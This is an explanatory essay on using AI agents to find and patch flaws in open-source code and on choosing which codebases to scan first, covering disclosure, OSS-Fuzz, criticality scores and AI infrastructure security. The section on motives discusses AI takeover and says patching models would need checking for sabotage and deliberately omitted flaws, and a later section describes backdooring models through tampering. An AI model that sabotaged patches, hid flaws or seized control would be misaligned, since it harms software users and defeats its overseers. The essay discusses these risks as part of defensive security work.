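# Using AI agents to find and patch security flaws in open-source software, and choosing which codebases come first

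## What the proposal is and the background it needs

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It opens files, runs programs, reads the output and picks its next step. Agents can now read large codebases, find security flaws and write patches. The proposal is to have agents find flaws in the open-source code that much of the world's software depends on, and submit fixes before attackers find them.

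The code in question is open source, so anyone may read it and, within the terms of its licence, reuse it. Each project keeps its code in a repository, an online store of files with a record of every change. Anyone can suggest a change, but the project's maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide what goes in. Other programmers build on the project instead of solving the same problem again, and it becomes a dependency of their programs. The original project is upstream, and everything that includes its code is downstream. A popular library can have thousands of downstream users, most of them unknown to its maintainers. An upstream flaw exposes all of these users, and attackers can read the code as easily as defenders can, but a single upstream fix can in principle repair the flaw for everyone.

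### One flaw, from discovery to an updated machine

Thumbkit, a hypothetical library, makes small previews of image files. A photo-sharing site, a chat app and an office printer all include it.

To open an image, Thumbkit reads the width and height from the start of the file, multiplies them together and then by four (each pixel takes four bytes), and reserves that much memory. It stores the result as a 32-bit number, which wraps round to zero after 4,294,967,295. Suppose an attacker makes a file that declares a width of 65,536 and a height of 16,385. The image needs 65,536 × 16,385 × 4 = 4,295,229,440 bytes, but the stored number wraps round to 262,144, which is enough for only one row of pixels. Thumbkit reserves that much memory and starts copying the image. From the second row on, data from the attacker's file overwrites memory that other parts of the program are using. A skilled attacker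 can often use this to take control of the whole program.

Programmers call this a buffer overflow, and it is a vulnerability. *Vulnerabilities* (2022), a page from the US standards agency NIST, gives the commonly used definition of a vulnerability as a weakness in the logic of software or hardware that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability when someone exploits it. An intruder at the photo site could harm all three by reading private pictures, altering them or taking the site down. A bug that only makes every preview slightly too dark is not a vulnerability, because an intruder couldn't use it to do any of these things.

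Before anyone can find the flaw, somebody has to pick Thumbkit out of a vast number of public repositories, a step called *selection*. It would be reasonable to pick Thumbkit because many products include it and it opens files from strangers.

*Discovery* comes next. The agent reads the code, notices that nothing checks the size before the multiplication, and reports a candidate, meaning a possible flaw. Anthropic (2026) counts every distinct crash or hypothesis that its model Claude produces as a candidate, before anyone has sorted them, on the public dashboard of its scanning programme. The candidate in Thumbkit may not be a real flaw, because another part of the code might reject any image taller than 10,000 pixels and so keep dangerous values from reaching the multiplication.

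So the agent moves to *confirmation*. It builds an image file with those dimensions and gives it to Thumbkit, which crashes. The file is now a proof of concept that anyone can use to reproduce the crash.

A confirmed flaw usually gets a severity rating. The standard scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In its recent versions, a score of 0.1 to 3.9 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical. According to NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics*, CVSS "is not a measure of risk". If Thumbkit's flaw scores 8.8, for example, that score is the same for a site that opens strangers' pictures all day and a museum that runs Thumbkit on its own scans, though the site faces far more risk. A high score can also reflect missing information. When a vendor announces a flaw but withholds all the details, the staff of NIST's National Vulnerability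 Database assume the worst case and enter 10.0.

The *fix* is a few lines long. Thumbkit should do the multiplication using a larger integer type and refuse the file if the result exceeds a limit. The agent writes this change and adds a test that opens the bad image, so that nobody reintroduces the flaw by accident.

At this point the finder has to tell the maintainers without telling everyone else. Publishing the flaw immediately would show attackers how to exploit it before users had a fix, while keeping it secret indefinitely would leave users exposed to anyone who found it independently. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure. The *CERT Guide to CVD*, from CERT/CC, which has coordinated such cases since 1988, describes this as gathering information from finders, arranging how the affected parties share it, and then disclosing the flaw and its remedy to the public. A deadline keeps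 the process moving. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a longstanding software industry convention that finders publish 90 days after discovery, or around 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. Individual finders set their own terms, and Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* policy gives shorter targets of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest.

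In the *review* stage, a maintainer reads the private report, runs the proof of concept and studies the patch. She may reject the patch, or rewrite it because, for example, she knows of astronomers who open images larger than the new limit allows. When she is satisfied, she merges the change. In the *release* stage, the project publishes a new numbered version of Thumbkit with a notice that it fixes a security flaw.

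The notice carries an identifier from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list that began in 1999. The MITRE Corporation maintains the list with US government sponsorship but does not repair the flaws on it. NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* explains that MITRE and a network of authorised organisations can reserve a number while the details are still incomplete. The published entry describes the type of flaw, the vendor and the affected code. The identifier mainly ensures that two people discussing the Thumbkit flaw mean the same one. NIST then adds severity scores and a machine-readable list of affected products, which a company's inventory software can use to raise an alarm. NIST now focuses that work on a subset of entries, chiefly flaws that attackers are already exploiting, software in federal use and software that a presidential order classes as critical, so Thumbkit's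 entry might not receive these additions.

*Deployment* is the last stage, and a fix protects no one until it happens. The photo site's engineers rebuild their service with the new Thumbkit and restart the servers. The chat company ships an update, which removes the flaw from each phone that installs it. The printer's owner has to wait for the manufacturer to release an update.

CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* puts some of these steps in a different order: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation. The researcher reports the flaw first, then whoever is responsible for the code checks the claim and repairs it. The AI proposal moves the checking and a first draft of the repair ahead of the report, so the finder does this work. Maintainers' organisations want this too. In *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, a guide from two open-source foundations,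 Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026) ask researchers to send a proof of concept, a proposed patch and test cases because "Fixes are more important than findings." CERT/CC's phases don't include choosing which codebases to examine. A lone researcher can pick any codebase, but a programme meant to cover the world's important software has to decide which ones come first.

### Ten years of OSS-Fuzz

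Automated searches for flaws in open-source code predate AI agents. One method, fuzzing, runs a program on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs until one makes it fail. A fuzzer for Thumbkit would start from a few ordinary images, change bytes at random, keep the altered files that reach new parts of the code, and alter those again. A second tool, a sanitizer, stops the program as soon as it accesses memory it shouldn't, because many overflows would otherwise cause no visible crash.

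Google began offering continuous fuzzing as a free service to open-source projects on 1 December 2016. *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (2016) invited projects with a large user base or a critical place in global IT infrastructure, criteria that Google deliberately left open to interpretation. A participating project supplies a fuzz target, a small program that passes inputs to a chosen function. Google's machines run the fuzzers continuously, notify the maintainers of a crash, and later check whether the crash has gone. Projects that join accept a 90-day disclosure deadline. Google's main example at the launch was FreeType, a library that draws text on more than a billion devices. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow there a few hours after the change that caused it. The maintainer fixed it and the service automatically checked the fix within the same day. This example is about as favourable as Google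 could have picked, because the mistake was new and the developer had signed up early.

Google's OSS-Fuzz service had "helped identify and fix" more than 13,000 vulnerabilities across 1,000 projects by May 2025, according to its repository. The word "fix" slightly overstates the result. Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out in *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with Agentic AI in OSS-Fuzz* that repair is often manual and that flaws may stay open. They cite a 2021 study in which the median OSS-Fuzz bug took 5.3 days to fix, but one in ten was still unfixed at the 90-day deadline. For their experiments, they gathered 45 already public vulnerabilities that no maintainer had patched.

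OSS-Fuzz automated discovery and confirmation together, because an input that crashes the program also proves that the flaw exists. For most of its history, it left the fix to people. A fuzzer reaches only the code that a fuzz target leads to, and it detects only failures that a machine can recognise. Suppose that Thumbkit's file format ends with a checksum, a number computed from the rest of the file. Nearly every random change then makes the checksum wrong, and Thumbkit rejects the file before it gets to the faulty multiplication, unless somebody has written the fuzz target to bypass the check. An agent can read the checksum routine and compute the right value, and it can also attempt the repair. The newer proposal is meant to use agents for both tasks, finding flaws that fuzzers miss and writing fixes.

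### Two reasons for doing it

The plan to use AI to find and patch security flaws in nearly all important open-source code was in circulation before any company did this at scale. A writer who publishes as niplav examined it in *Patching All Security-Relevant Open-Source Software* on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay was out by the start of May 2025, because *March-April 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), a newsletter that quotes it at length, lists a 2 May workshop as upcoming. It probably dates from December 2024 or later, because it uses prices for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google first made available that month.

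niplav did not claim to have invented the plan. The essay presents it as one of the measures people were already discussing against an AI takeover, an attempt by AI systems to seize control from humans. Such a system would presumably have to break into computers it had no right to use, and repaired software gives it fewer ways in. AI companies would therefore run their internal models over the software that the internet rests on and submit patches for every flaw the models could find. niplav compares this to a vastly larger, automated Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability hunters, and thinks the plan good on balance. The essay's complaint is that its advocates had skipped the hard parts: maintainers who work at human speed, flaws in hardware that no software patch fully cures, and a bill of perhaps $1.9 billion with nobody's name on it.

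The newsletter's author, who counts as an advocate by niplav's description and more or less accepts the label, replied with a variant. An AI system would write each patch together with a mathematical proof that the patch meets a specification. Maintainers who distrust machine-written code would help write the specification, and would then need to trust only the specification and the program that checks the proof. The same author doubted that the whole effort was worth its price because open-source software "is pretty hardened already", citing curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, which had 23 CVEs in 2023 and 18 in 2024. niplav answered in the comments under the essay that curl is an old project with an unusually dedicated developer. That objection is fair, and Zhang and colleagues give a contrasting case in the video software ffmpeg, where OSS-Fuzz alone has reported more than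 400 bugs. Another problem with the argument is that a CVE count includes only the flaws that people found and published, so it depends on how hard they looked, and the proposal is to look much harder.

*Operation Patchlight*, by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposes nearly the same plan for reasons that don't involve AI takeover. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published it on 11 August 2025. Brundage is concerned about hospitals, power grids and banks, which run on open-source components and which criminals and hostile states already attack. Brundage sees a market failure, because a single ransomware attack can earn the attackers millions, while the benefit of a repaired library is spread so thinly over its users that each waits for someone else to pay. The proposed solution is a national programme costing $2.4 billion over three years, with two parts. "Fix"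 would give maintainers early access to the best models and fund non-profit groups to scan and patch the most heavily used projects. "Empower" would fund AI tools that help the people who run critical infrastructure install the patches.

niplav's essay doesn't cover the second half, since it follows a patch only about as far as the maintainer's decision to merge it. Brundage cites an average of 491 days to apply critical security updates to hospital equipment. If that is even roughly right, a programme that ends once patches are merged does little for a hospital for more than a year.

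The two aims also imply different standards of success. Brundage wants to make attacks more expensive, and partial progress helps with that because criminal gangs can no longer use a repaired flaw, and many will give up or go elsewhere. A defence against takeover has to hold against an attacker that may be at least as good at finding flaws as the scanner, and that needs only a few of the flaws the scanner missed. It also raises a difficulty that niplav doesn't list, which is that the AI companies' own most capable models would do the patching. Those models are among the systems that people who fear a takeover are least inclined to trust, so somebody would have to check the patches for sabotage and the scan for deliberate omissions. The difference matters less for the early work, since both plans would begin with software that many other systems rely on.

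Several companies put the proposal into practice in 2026. In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, through which selected companies use its model Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes OpenAI's programme, in which the security firm's engineers sort the findings and work on fixes with maintainers. Google already had a flaw-finding agent called Big Sleep, and in July it connected OSS-Fuzz to CodeMender, a repair agent that Google DeepMind (2025) had introduced the previous October. When OSS-Fuzz finds a memory-safety flaw in a C or C++ project, it can now attach a proposed patch to its report, according to Kilian and Ingram (2026) in *From Finding to Fixing*. In March, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2026) announced in *Our latest investment in open source security for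 the AI era* that Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, which hosts many of the repositories concerned, would join Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in funding security work through Alpha-Omega. Brundage had singled out Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project, as the one to build on.

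## How to choose which codebases to scan first

Scanning is cheap for the companies that do it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a thousand runs over OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000, and several hundred runs over ffmpeg cost roughly $10,000. At the ffmpeg price, scanning a thousand codebases of that size would cost $10 million. If scanning were the only expense, a company could start with any codebase and continue through the rest.

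There are too few people to review and patch the flaws that scans find. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had collected 37,966 candidates from its open-source scans, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, most of which no outside firm had checked, and had patched 629 of the flaws. OpenAI's Patch the Planet is also limited by staff time, since each project it selects gets one Trail of Bits engineer for one week. Choosing a codebase therefore means committing someone's time to it, and the resulting fix still has to reach the people who run the software.

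Because scanning takes fewer resources than having a person check the results, a programme can use loose criteria to choose which codebases to scan, then much stricter ones to choose which codebases' candidate flaws a person will check.

### What makes a codebase important

The most common measure is the number of dependents, meaning the programs that need a given library. Package registries, the online catalogues from which programmers download libraries, can count these because each package lists what it needs. But counting only direct dependents understates a library's reach. Suppose four frameworks use Thumbkit, the image library from the earlier example, and 5,000 programs use each framework. Thumbkit then has four direct dependents and up to 20,000 indirect ones. Neither number includes the office printer, because its manufacturer copied the code into a closed product that isn't listed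 in any registry.

Ranking codebases by their number of dependents gives a hospital the same weight as a hobbyist's website. Brundage's plan for the Institute for Progress (IFP) would put "load-bearing" projects first, especially those that critical infrastructure uses heavily. That is a better target, but it requires finding out what software hospitals and power stations run, and the plan sensibly includes money for that work.

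A second measure is exposure to untrusted input, or how easily a stranger's data can reach the code. Thumbkit is highly exposed at the photo site but barely exposed at the museum, which opens only its own scans. Thumbkit's maintainers often can't tell which kind of user they have, and the museum's exposure would rise if it started accepting pictures from visitors.

Privileges, the things a program may do on its machine, matter because an attacker who takes over the program gets them too. The core of an operating system can do nearly anything, so finding and fixing flaws there is worth a lot of effort. Privileges are a poor measure for libraries, which run with those of whatever program loads them. Thumbkit might have almost no privileges inside a well-designed chat app but full control of a printer when the printer's software loads it.

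Many scanning programmes favour memory-unsafe code, written in languages such as C and C++ that let a program write outside the memory it has reserved. Carlini and colleagues give four reasons for concentrating on it. Operating systems and browsers rely on these languages. The easy bugs in such heavily audited code are gone, so those that remain are a good test of a model. A sanitizer can confirm a memory error with almost no doubt. The team also had long experience with this kind of flaw. Only the first reason concerns the harm a flaw could do. The others concern what is instructive or convenient for the finder, and following them too closely would mean missing serious flaws of other kinds. Anthropic's scans also found flaws that were not memory errors, including a complete authentication bypass in the chat server Rocket.Chat, with a CVSS score of 9.8, and a flaw in the publishing system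 Ghost that let strangers read its database.

A record of past flaws, like curl's CVE counts, depends on how hard people have looked for them. Korczynski and Korczynski, of the security firm Ada Logics, audited 25 open-source AI projects in late 2024 and early 2025. Twelve had no CVEs from the previous two years, and the auditors found no sign of security work on those projects. They added fuzzing to one of the 25 and found nearly 50 bugs, at least ten of them relevant to security.

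The last of the usual measures is maintainer capacity, the time and skill that a project has for reading reports and merging fixes. Of the 25 AI projects, two were entirely inactive and 16 had no security policy, the document that tells a finder how to report a flaw privately. Neglected code probably contains more flaws, but reporting one is less likely to lead to a fix. A ranking that simply adds or subtracts points for low capacity will therefore misplace some projects.

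### The criticality score

Google and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, tried to reduce importance to a single number. OpenSSF's *criticality score* draws on a project's public activity on GitHub and uses an algorithm by the programmer Rob Pike. The Linux Foundation's *LF Open Source Index*, which relies on the score to decide which outside projects to cover, writes the formula out:

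$$C_{\text{project}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i \alpha_i}\sum_i \alpha_i\,\frac{\log(1+S_i)}{\log(1+\max(S_i,\,T_i))}$$

Here $C_{\text{project}}$ is the score, from 0 for the least critical project to 1 for the most critical, and $\sum_i$ means adding up over ten parameters, such as the project's age. For each parameter $i$, $S_i$ is the project's value, $\alpha_i$ is the weight, and $T_i$ is a threshold. $\max(S_i, T_i)$ is the larger of the value and the threshold, so the fraction reaches 1 at the threshold and stays there. The logarithm makes early gains count most, so going from 9 contributors to 99 raises the score as much as going from 99 to 999.

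The table below applies the formula to two invented projects. Panelboard is a busy three-year-old tool that draws charts of a company's data. Thumbkit is fifteen years old, and nobody has changed it for 14 months because it works as intended. An issue is a public bug report or request, and a commit message is the note that a programmer attaches to a change. OpenSSF roughly estimates how many other projects depend on a project by counting mentions of it in commit messages, and both projects have 1,000 mentions.

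| Parameter | Weight | Threshold | Panelboard: value | Panelboard: adds | Thumbkit: value | Thumbkit: adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age in months | 1 | 120 | 36 | 0.753 | 180 | 1.000 |
| Months since last update | −1 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 14 | −0.565 |
| Contributors | 2 | 5,000 | 800 | 1.570 | 9 | 0.541 |
| Contributors' organisations | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.000 | 1 | 0.289 |
| Commits per week, past year | 1 | 1,000 | 60 | 0.595 | 0 | 0 |
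| Releases, past year | 0.5 | 26 | 26 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| Issues closed, past 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 | 900 | 0.399 | 0 | 0 |
| Issues updated, past 90 days | 0.5 | 5,000 | 1,500 | 0.429 | 3 | 0.081 |
| Comments per issue, past 90 days | 1 | 15 | 4 | 0.580 | 1 | 0.250 |
| Mentions in commit messages | 2 | 500,000 | 1,000 | 1.053 | 1,000 | 1.053 |
| Sum | 8.5 | | | 6.88 | | 2.65 |

For example, Thumbkit's nine contributors add 2 × log(10) / log(5,001) = 0.541 to its sum. Dividing each sum by 8.5 gives Panelboard a score of 0.81 and Thumbkit a score of 0.31.

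(The weights add up to 8.5 because one of them is negative. The Linux Foundation's own worked example adds them to 9.5 and arrives at 0.841 for a project that should get 0.941. OpenSSF's published score for Kubernetes, 0.99107, comes out right only with 8.5. One odd result is that a project at every positive threshold with an update this month would get 1.12 from the formula as printed, which is above the supposed maximum.)

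The two projects have the same number of apparent dependents, so the whole gap comes from age and activity. More dependents would not close it, because Thumbkit's score would rise only to 0.42 even if commit messages mentioned it 500,000 times, the most that the formula counts. OpenSSF reasons that activity suggests use, and that people are less likely to rely on a project with no recent commits. This is a fair guess about the average project but a bad one about a small, finished library. scivision.dev's *Open Source Criticality Score* compares the number to an academic's h-index, which gives only partial information, and raises the question of what happens to fundamental libraries with infrequent updates. OpenSSF concedes that there will always be exceptions and calls the commit-message count "hack-ish". Its published lists also leave out all projects hosted outside GitHub.

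Google's *OSS-Fuzz Reward Program Rules* give a score of 0.7 or above as an example of what gets a project accepted. Panelboard would meet that threshold, but Thumbkit wouldn't. Google also still accepts projects on the broader criteria it set in 2016, so somebody who knew about the printers could argue Thumbkit's case. Google's *Finding Critical Open Source Projects* (2020) suggested that an organisation could also add its own usage data and recompute the score. The printer manufacturer could do that if it has kept records of the software in its printers.

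GitHub stars, which users give to bookmark projects they like, are an even worse guide, because people star the software they choose and see. GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale* gives two examples. Oh My Zsh, which customises a programmer's command line, has more than 160,000 stars. Charset-Normalizer, a 4,000-line Python library that handles text encodings, gets about 20 million downloads a day, but most of its users never chose it because it comes with other packages that need it. The download count overstates the number of users, since an automated build system may fetch the library many times. Even so, a flaw in the library could reach a huge number of programs whose authors have never heard of it.

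### Asking a language model to rank them

A language model can use information that activity counts leave out, such as what a program is for and whether it opens files from strangers. Caleb Gross, a security researcher who publishes as noperator, argued in an October 2025 talk that when a model scores each repository from 1 to 10 for sorting, the scores bunch up at the top of the scale. Human scoring has the same problem. More than 200 of that year's CVEs already had a CVSS score of exactly 10, so the scores don't help anyone decide which of those to look at first.

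Gross's open-source tool, Raink, avoids the bunching by having the model rank small batches of repositories. Comparing every pair would also avoid it, but 2,700 repositories make about 3.6 million pairs. Raink shuffles the list, splits it into groups of around ten and asks the model to put each group in order. It then reshuffles and repeats, so that each repository is compared with different ones, and records which repositories keep ranking near the top. It discards the lower-ranked part of the list and ranks the rest again. If each round used ten shuffles and removed half the list, 2,700 repositories would take about 5,400 calls to the model. The tool can also stop early once the boundary between the top repositories and the rest stops moving. The bottom of the list is never properly ordered, but choosing what to scan first doesn't require that.

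Gross ran this on about 2,700 of the most-starred C, C++ and Python repositories on GitHub. In the prompt, Gross asked which were most widely used, which did security-sensitive or safety-critical work, and which parsed untrusted input. The Linux kernel came first, and Redis (a database), Chromium (the browser Chrome is based on) and openpilot (driver-assistance software for cars) also ranked high. The list looks sensible. Openpilot is a useful find because a count of dependents would probably have missed it.

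It is still hard to say how good the method is. Gross judged the output by whether it matched what an experienced researcher would pick, and adjusted the prompt when it did not. This shows that the tool can reproduce an expert's intuition with little effort, which is useful, but not that the intuition is right. The starting list also came from star counts, so a library like Thumbkit would never have been considered. Starting from a registry's list of indirect dependencies would be an easy improvement.

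The evidence is firmer for a related task, rating the severity of individual flaws. Carlini and colleagues report that professional reviewers agreed exactly with Claude's rating in 89% of 198 cases. Agreement weakened as the programme grew. By late May 2026, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical, and Anthropic counted 1,587 as real flaws but only 1,094 as high or critical. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) looks at 27 findings that had received CVEs. The model's rating differed from the later rating for 14 of them, and was too high for 13 of those.

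One of the 13 was in Temporal, a system that coordinates long-running jobs across servers. The model rated the flaw critical, but Temporal's maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential to use it. Twenty-seven cases is a small sample, but the explanation is convincing, since source code seldom shows how people deploy a program or what access an attacker would already need. A model that ranks whole repositories lacks the same information. Its ranking is good enough for choosing what to scan, where a mistake wastes some computing time. Deciding where people should spend a week of work requires talking to someone who runs the software, or at least to a maintainer.

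### How the existing programmes choose

Most existing programmes choose projects through applications and judgement, and formulas play only a minor part. Alpha-Omega began with two tracks. For Alpha, staff picked important projects by hand, drawing on OpenSSF's "Census" analysis of critical open-source software. Omega was to run automated tools over at least 10,000 widely deployed projects. Maintainers now apply for grants in quarterly rounds. In *How to Apply*, Alpha-Omega asks them to explain why their project is critical infrastructure, how secure it is now, what the money would change and how soon work could start. Evaluators give most weight to the expected effect on security and to how well the applicant works with Alpha-Omega's staff in drafting the plan.

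GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund pays maintainers $10,000 to attend a three-week security course. Projects should be actively maintained, widely used and critical to the supply chain, according to *Opportunity*, a notice from Open Source Collective to the projects whose money it manages. The application form also requires "an active and growing set of users". Funders can refer projects, and GitHub approaches some itself. It contacted evcc, which then applied and went before a selection committee, according to evcc's *Strengthening Security with the GitHub Secure Open Source Fund*.

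These rules make sense for a course, which maintainers have to attend, but they put a finished library with one part-time maintainer at a disadvantage. GitHub seems to have noticed this, because after the first 71 projects, which included Charset-Normalizer, it said it wanted more maintainers from deeper in the dependency tree and more who look after critical dependencies alone.

OpenAI and Trail of Bits also take applications. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) names cURL, Python, the Go project and the cryptography library pyca/cryptography among the first participants, and each engagement starts by discussing where the maintainer wants help. This selects for maintainers who want the reports. By November 2026, Trail of Bits had counted 2,055 issues across 72 codebases, with 472 patches merged, or 23%. The equivalent share for Anthropic's disclosures is 12%. Asking maintainers first probably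 explains some of the gap, but it can't explain all of it, because Trail of Bits engineers also write the patches and the two programmes count different things.

Anthropic scans projects without waiting for them to apply. For its internal tests, it runs models against roughly a thousand repositories from OSS-Fuzz. These are convenient because Google has already judged the projects important and they come with thousands of ready-made entry points for testing, but the tests miss any project that OSS-Fuzz left out. For the wider programme, Anthropic describes its targets only as widely used open-source software. By May it had scanned more than 1,000 projects that it said underpin much of the internet and "much of our own infrastructure", so the choice of targets also bears on AI developers' own security. The published advisories cover well-known projects such as Linux, OpenSSL and PostgreSQL,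 as well as smaller, lesser-known components such as libexpat, which reads XML files for other programs, and dnsmasq, which often runs inside home routers.

### Estimating the harm prevented per hour

All these measures are stand-ins for the amount of harm that an hour of a reviewer's time prevents. A programme can try to estimate that directly:

$$\text{benefit per hour} = \frac{p \times m \times u \times H}{t}$$

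Here $p$ is the chance that the work turns up a serious flaw, $m$ is the chance that the maintainers merge a fix, and $u$ is the share of users who install it. $H$ is the harm avoided if every user installs the fix, in arbitrary points, and $t$ is the hours people spend on review. The numbers below are illustrative and don't describe any real project. Gatepost, the third repository, is a login server that a few large websites run and quickly update.

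| | Thumbkit | Gatepost | Panelboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious flaw ($p$) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a merged fix ($m$) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Share of users who update ($u$) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Harm avoided if all update ($H$) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Hours of review ($t$) | 20 | 18 | 10 |
| **Benefit per hour** | **12** | **9** | **6.3** |
| Benefit per hour if 10% of Thumbkit's users update | 1.5 | 9 | 6.3 |

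Thumbkit comes first, at 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 1,000 / 20 = 12 points an hour, although its criticality score was far below Panelboard's. Its maintainers are slow, but it probably has a serious flaw and a lot depends on it.

Suppose that most copies of Thumbkit are in printers and cameras, which seldom receive updates, so only one user in ten installs the fix. Thumbkit then falls to 1.5 points an hour and drops from first place to last. It falls behind Gatepost when fewer than 60% of its users update, and behind Panelboard when fewer than 42% do. The ranking changes because the share of users who update differs between projects. If that share halved for all three, every result would halve and the ranking would stay the same.

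Counting users can mislead here too, because $u$ should measure the share of the possible harm. If the one user in ten is the chat company, whose phones account for 70% of that harm, then $u$ should be 0.7 and Thumbkit ranks first again at 10.5. A programme may be able to raise $u$ by telling one or two large users about the fix.

These estimates are rough. If each of the five inputs is off by a factor of two in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 32, so Thumbkit's 12 and Gatepost's 9 are too close to rank one project above the other. The estimated chances of a merged fix may well be too high, since maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported, though many of those reports were recent. The calculation is more useful for showing which unknown to investigate first. For Thumbkit, it is plainly the share of users who update, and a few calls to manufacturers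 might narrow that down. For Gatepost, it is whether there is a serious flaw at all, and a scan can provide evidence about that before anyone commits a week to the project. If the scan finds nothing and the printers really don't update, the week should go to Panelboard.

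## Why software used by AI developers is put near the front

Software that AI developers use gets early attention partly because a few companies run it on machines that hold extremely valuable models, and partly because those same companies own the AI agents that scan for flaws.

When OpenAI launched Codex Security, its flaw-finding agent, it said it scans the open-source repositories it relies on most and passes serious findings to the maintainers. It named OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote servers, the encryption library GnuTLS, the browser Chromium and several others, and said the work had led to 14 CVEs. The list also includes Gogs, a small self-hosted alternative to GitHub, and Thorium, a malware-analysis platform from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. OpenAI may well run neither, so the list isn't a reliable inventory of its dependencies.

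Anthropic had already mentioned its own infrastructure when explaining what it scans. In May 2026, it also committed to scanning any open-source package it adopts in future. The commitment is a single clause and doesn't require the scan to be finished, or any flaws it finds to be fixed, before the package goes into use.

### The software beneath a model

Most of the software AI developers depend on is older than large language models, and other industries use it too. The table gives typical examples. A container packages a program with the files it needs and separates it from other programs on the same machine. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, which usually separates programs more strongly than a container does.

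| Layer | Examples | What it does for an AI developer | Who else relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system kernel | Linux | Controls each server's memory, files and devices | Most internet services |
| Containers and virtual machines | containerd, QEMU | Keep jobs, customers and AI agents apart | Cloud companies and their customers |
| Network and cryptography | OpenSSL, OpenSSH, curl | Encrypt traffic, handle logins, move data | Nearly everyone |
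| Training frameworks | PyTorch, Ray | Run the training calculations and spread them over many machines | Universities, firms that train their own models |
| Model servers | vLLM, SGLang | Load a finished model and answer requests | Firms that host models themselves |
| Build tools | Python's package registry PyPI, Sigstore | Fetch, assemble and verify code | Software developers in general |

*SoK* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 529 vulnerabilities reported between January 2023 and October 2024 in 75 language-model projects, which sit in the upper part of this stack. Half were in the application layer, which includes chat interfaces and tools that chain model calls. Another 43% were in the layer that trains, adapts and serves models. The second group is probably a better guide to a leading AI company's exposure, since such a company tends to write its own applications.

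Nvidia's CUDA, the software that most AI developers use to program its chips, is largely closed, so outsiders can't download and scan all of it. The research organisation RAND (2024) found that serious flaws kept turning up in the drivers for graphics processors (GPUs), and judged CUDA and PyTorch unlikely to be secure because of their sprawling dependencies or great flexibility. It also described LeftoverLocals, a GPU vulnerability that let one program read data another had left in the chip's memory, which might include model weights. The essay *Patching All Security-Relevant Open-Source Software* guesses that the newest GPUs are much less secure than ordinary processors because researchers have studied them less. Scanning open-source code won't find most of these flaws, but Nvidia can look for them itself with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave it as a launch partner.

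### What an attacker could gain

The best-known argument for giving this software priority concerns the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. RAND concentrated on weights because they combine the results of everything that went into training. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, while RAND put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief pays only the running cost. The thief can also use the model without its developer's restrictions or monitoring, and the developer can't recall the copy.

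A model server is an obvious target because it has to load the model's weights to answer requests. A flaw there might let an attacker run commands on the machine. The attacker would still have to reach the weights, which can take up terabytes, and copy them out of the developer's network.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes defences for both steps. The draft is for AI companies facing the strongest state attackers, whose operations are comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It would keep weights in an enclave that contains only the software it needs, and would physically limit how fast data can leave. At a limit of one megabit per second, copying out a 2-terabyte model would take about six months, whatever flaws the attacker had found. The software inside such an enclave would also make a short list of codebases to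 scan, so a company could check all of it very thoroughly, and removing a package would be better than patching it. The draft is meant to make this possible by 2028 or 2029, so few companies are likely to have such a short list yet.

*Tampering* is a separate danger. An attacker who can change the training data, training code or finished weights could give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a certain trigger. Everyone who used the model would get the altered version. Attackers have come close to the necessary access. RAND describes how somebody replaced a dependency of PyTorch's pre-release Linux packages with a malicious one that stole sensitive data from the machines that installed it. In April 2026, an attack on Axios, a popular JavaScript library, reached a developer tool at OpenAI, according to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. The attack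 could have let the attackers abuse the certificate that Macs use to verify OpenAI's software. Neither attack is known to have changed a model, so there is less evidence for this argument than for theft of data.

*Misuse of computing power* is well documented. RAND reports that attackers used flaws in Ray, which many leading AI companies run, to mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. In the attack on Ultralytics, a package of image-recognition models, intruders exploited a flaw to publish malicious versions that installed hidden miners. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes how users of other programs that included the package noticed the mining and reported it on GitHub. Mining mostly costs the owner money, and the owner can stop it. It would be more serious if an intruder used a company's cluster to run the company's own model, because few thieves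 own enough hardware to run a large one. Misuse of computing power is the weakest of the arguments on its own, but the mining cases show that criminals already get into AI systems through ordinary flaws.

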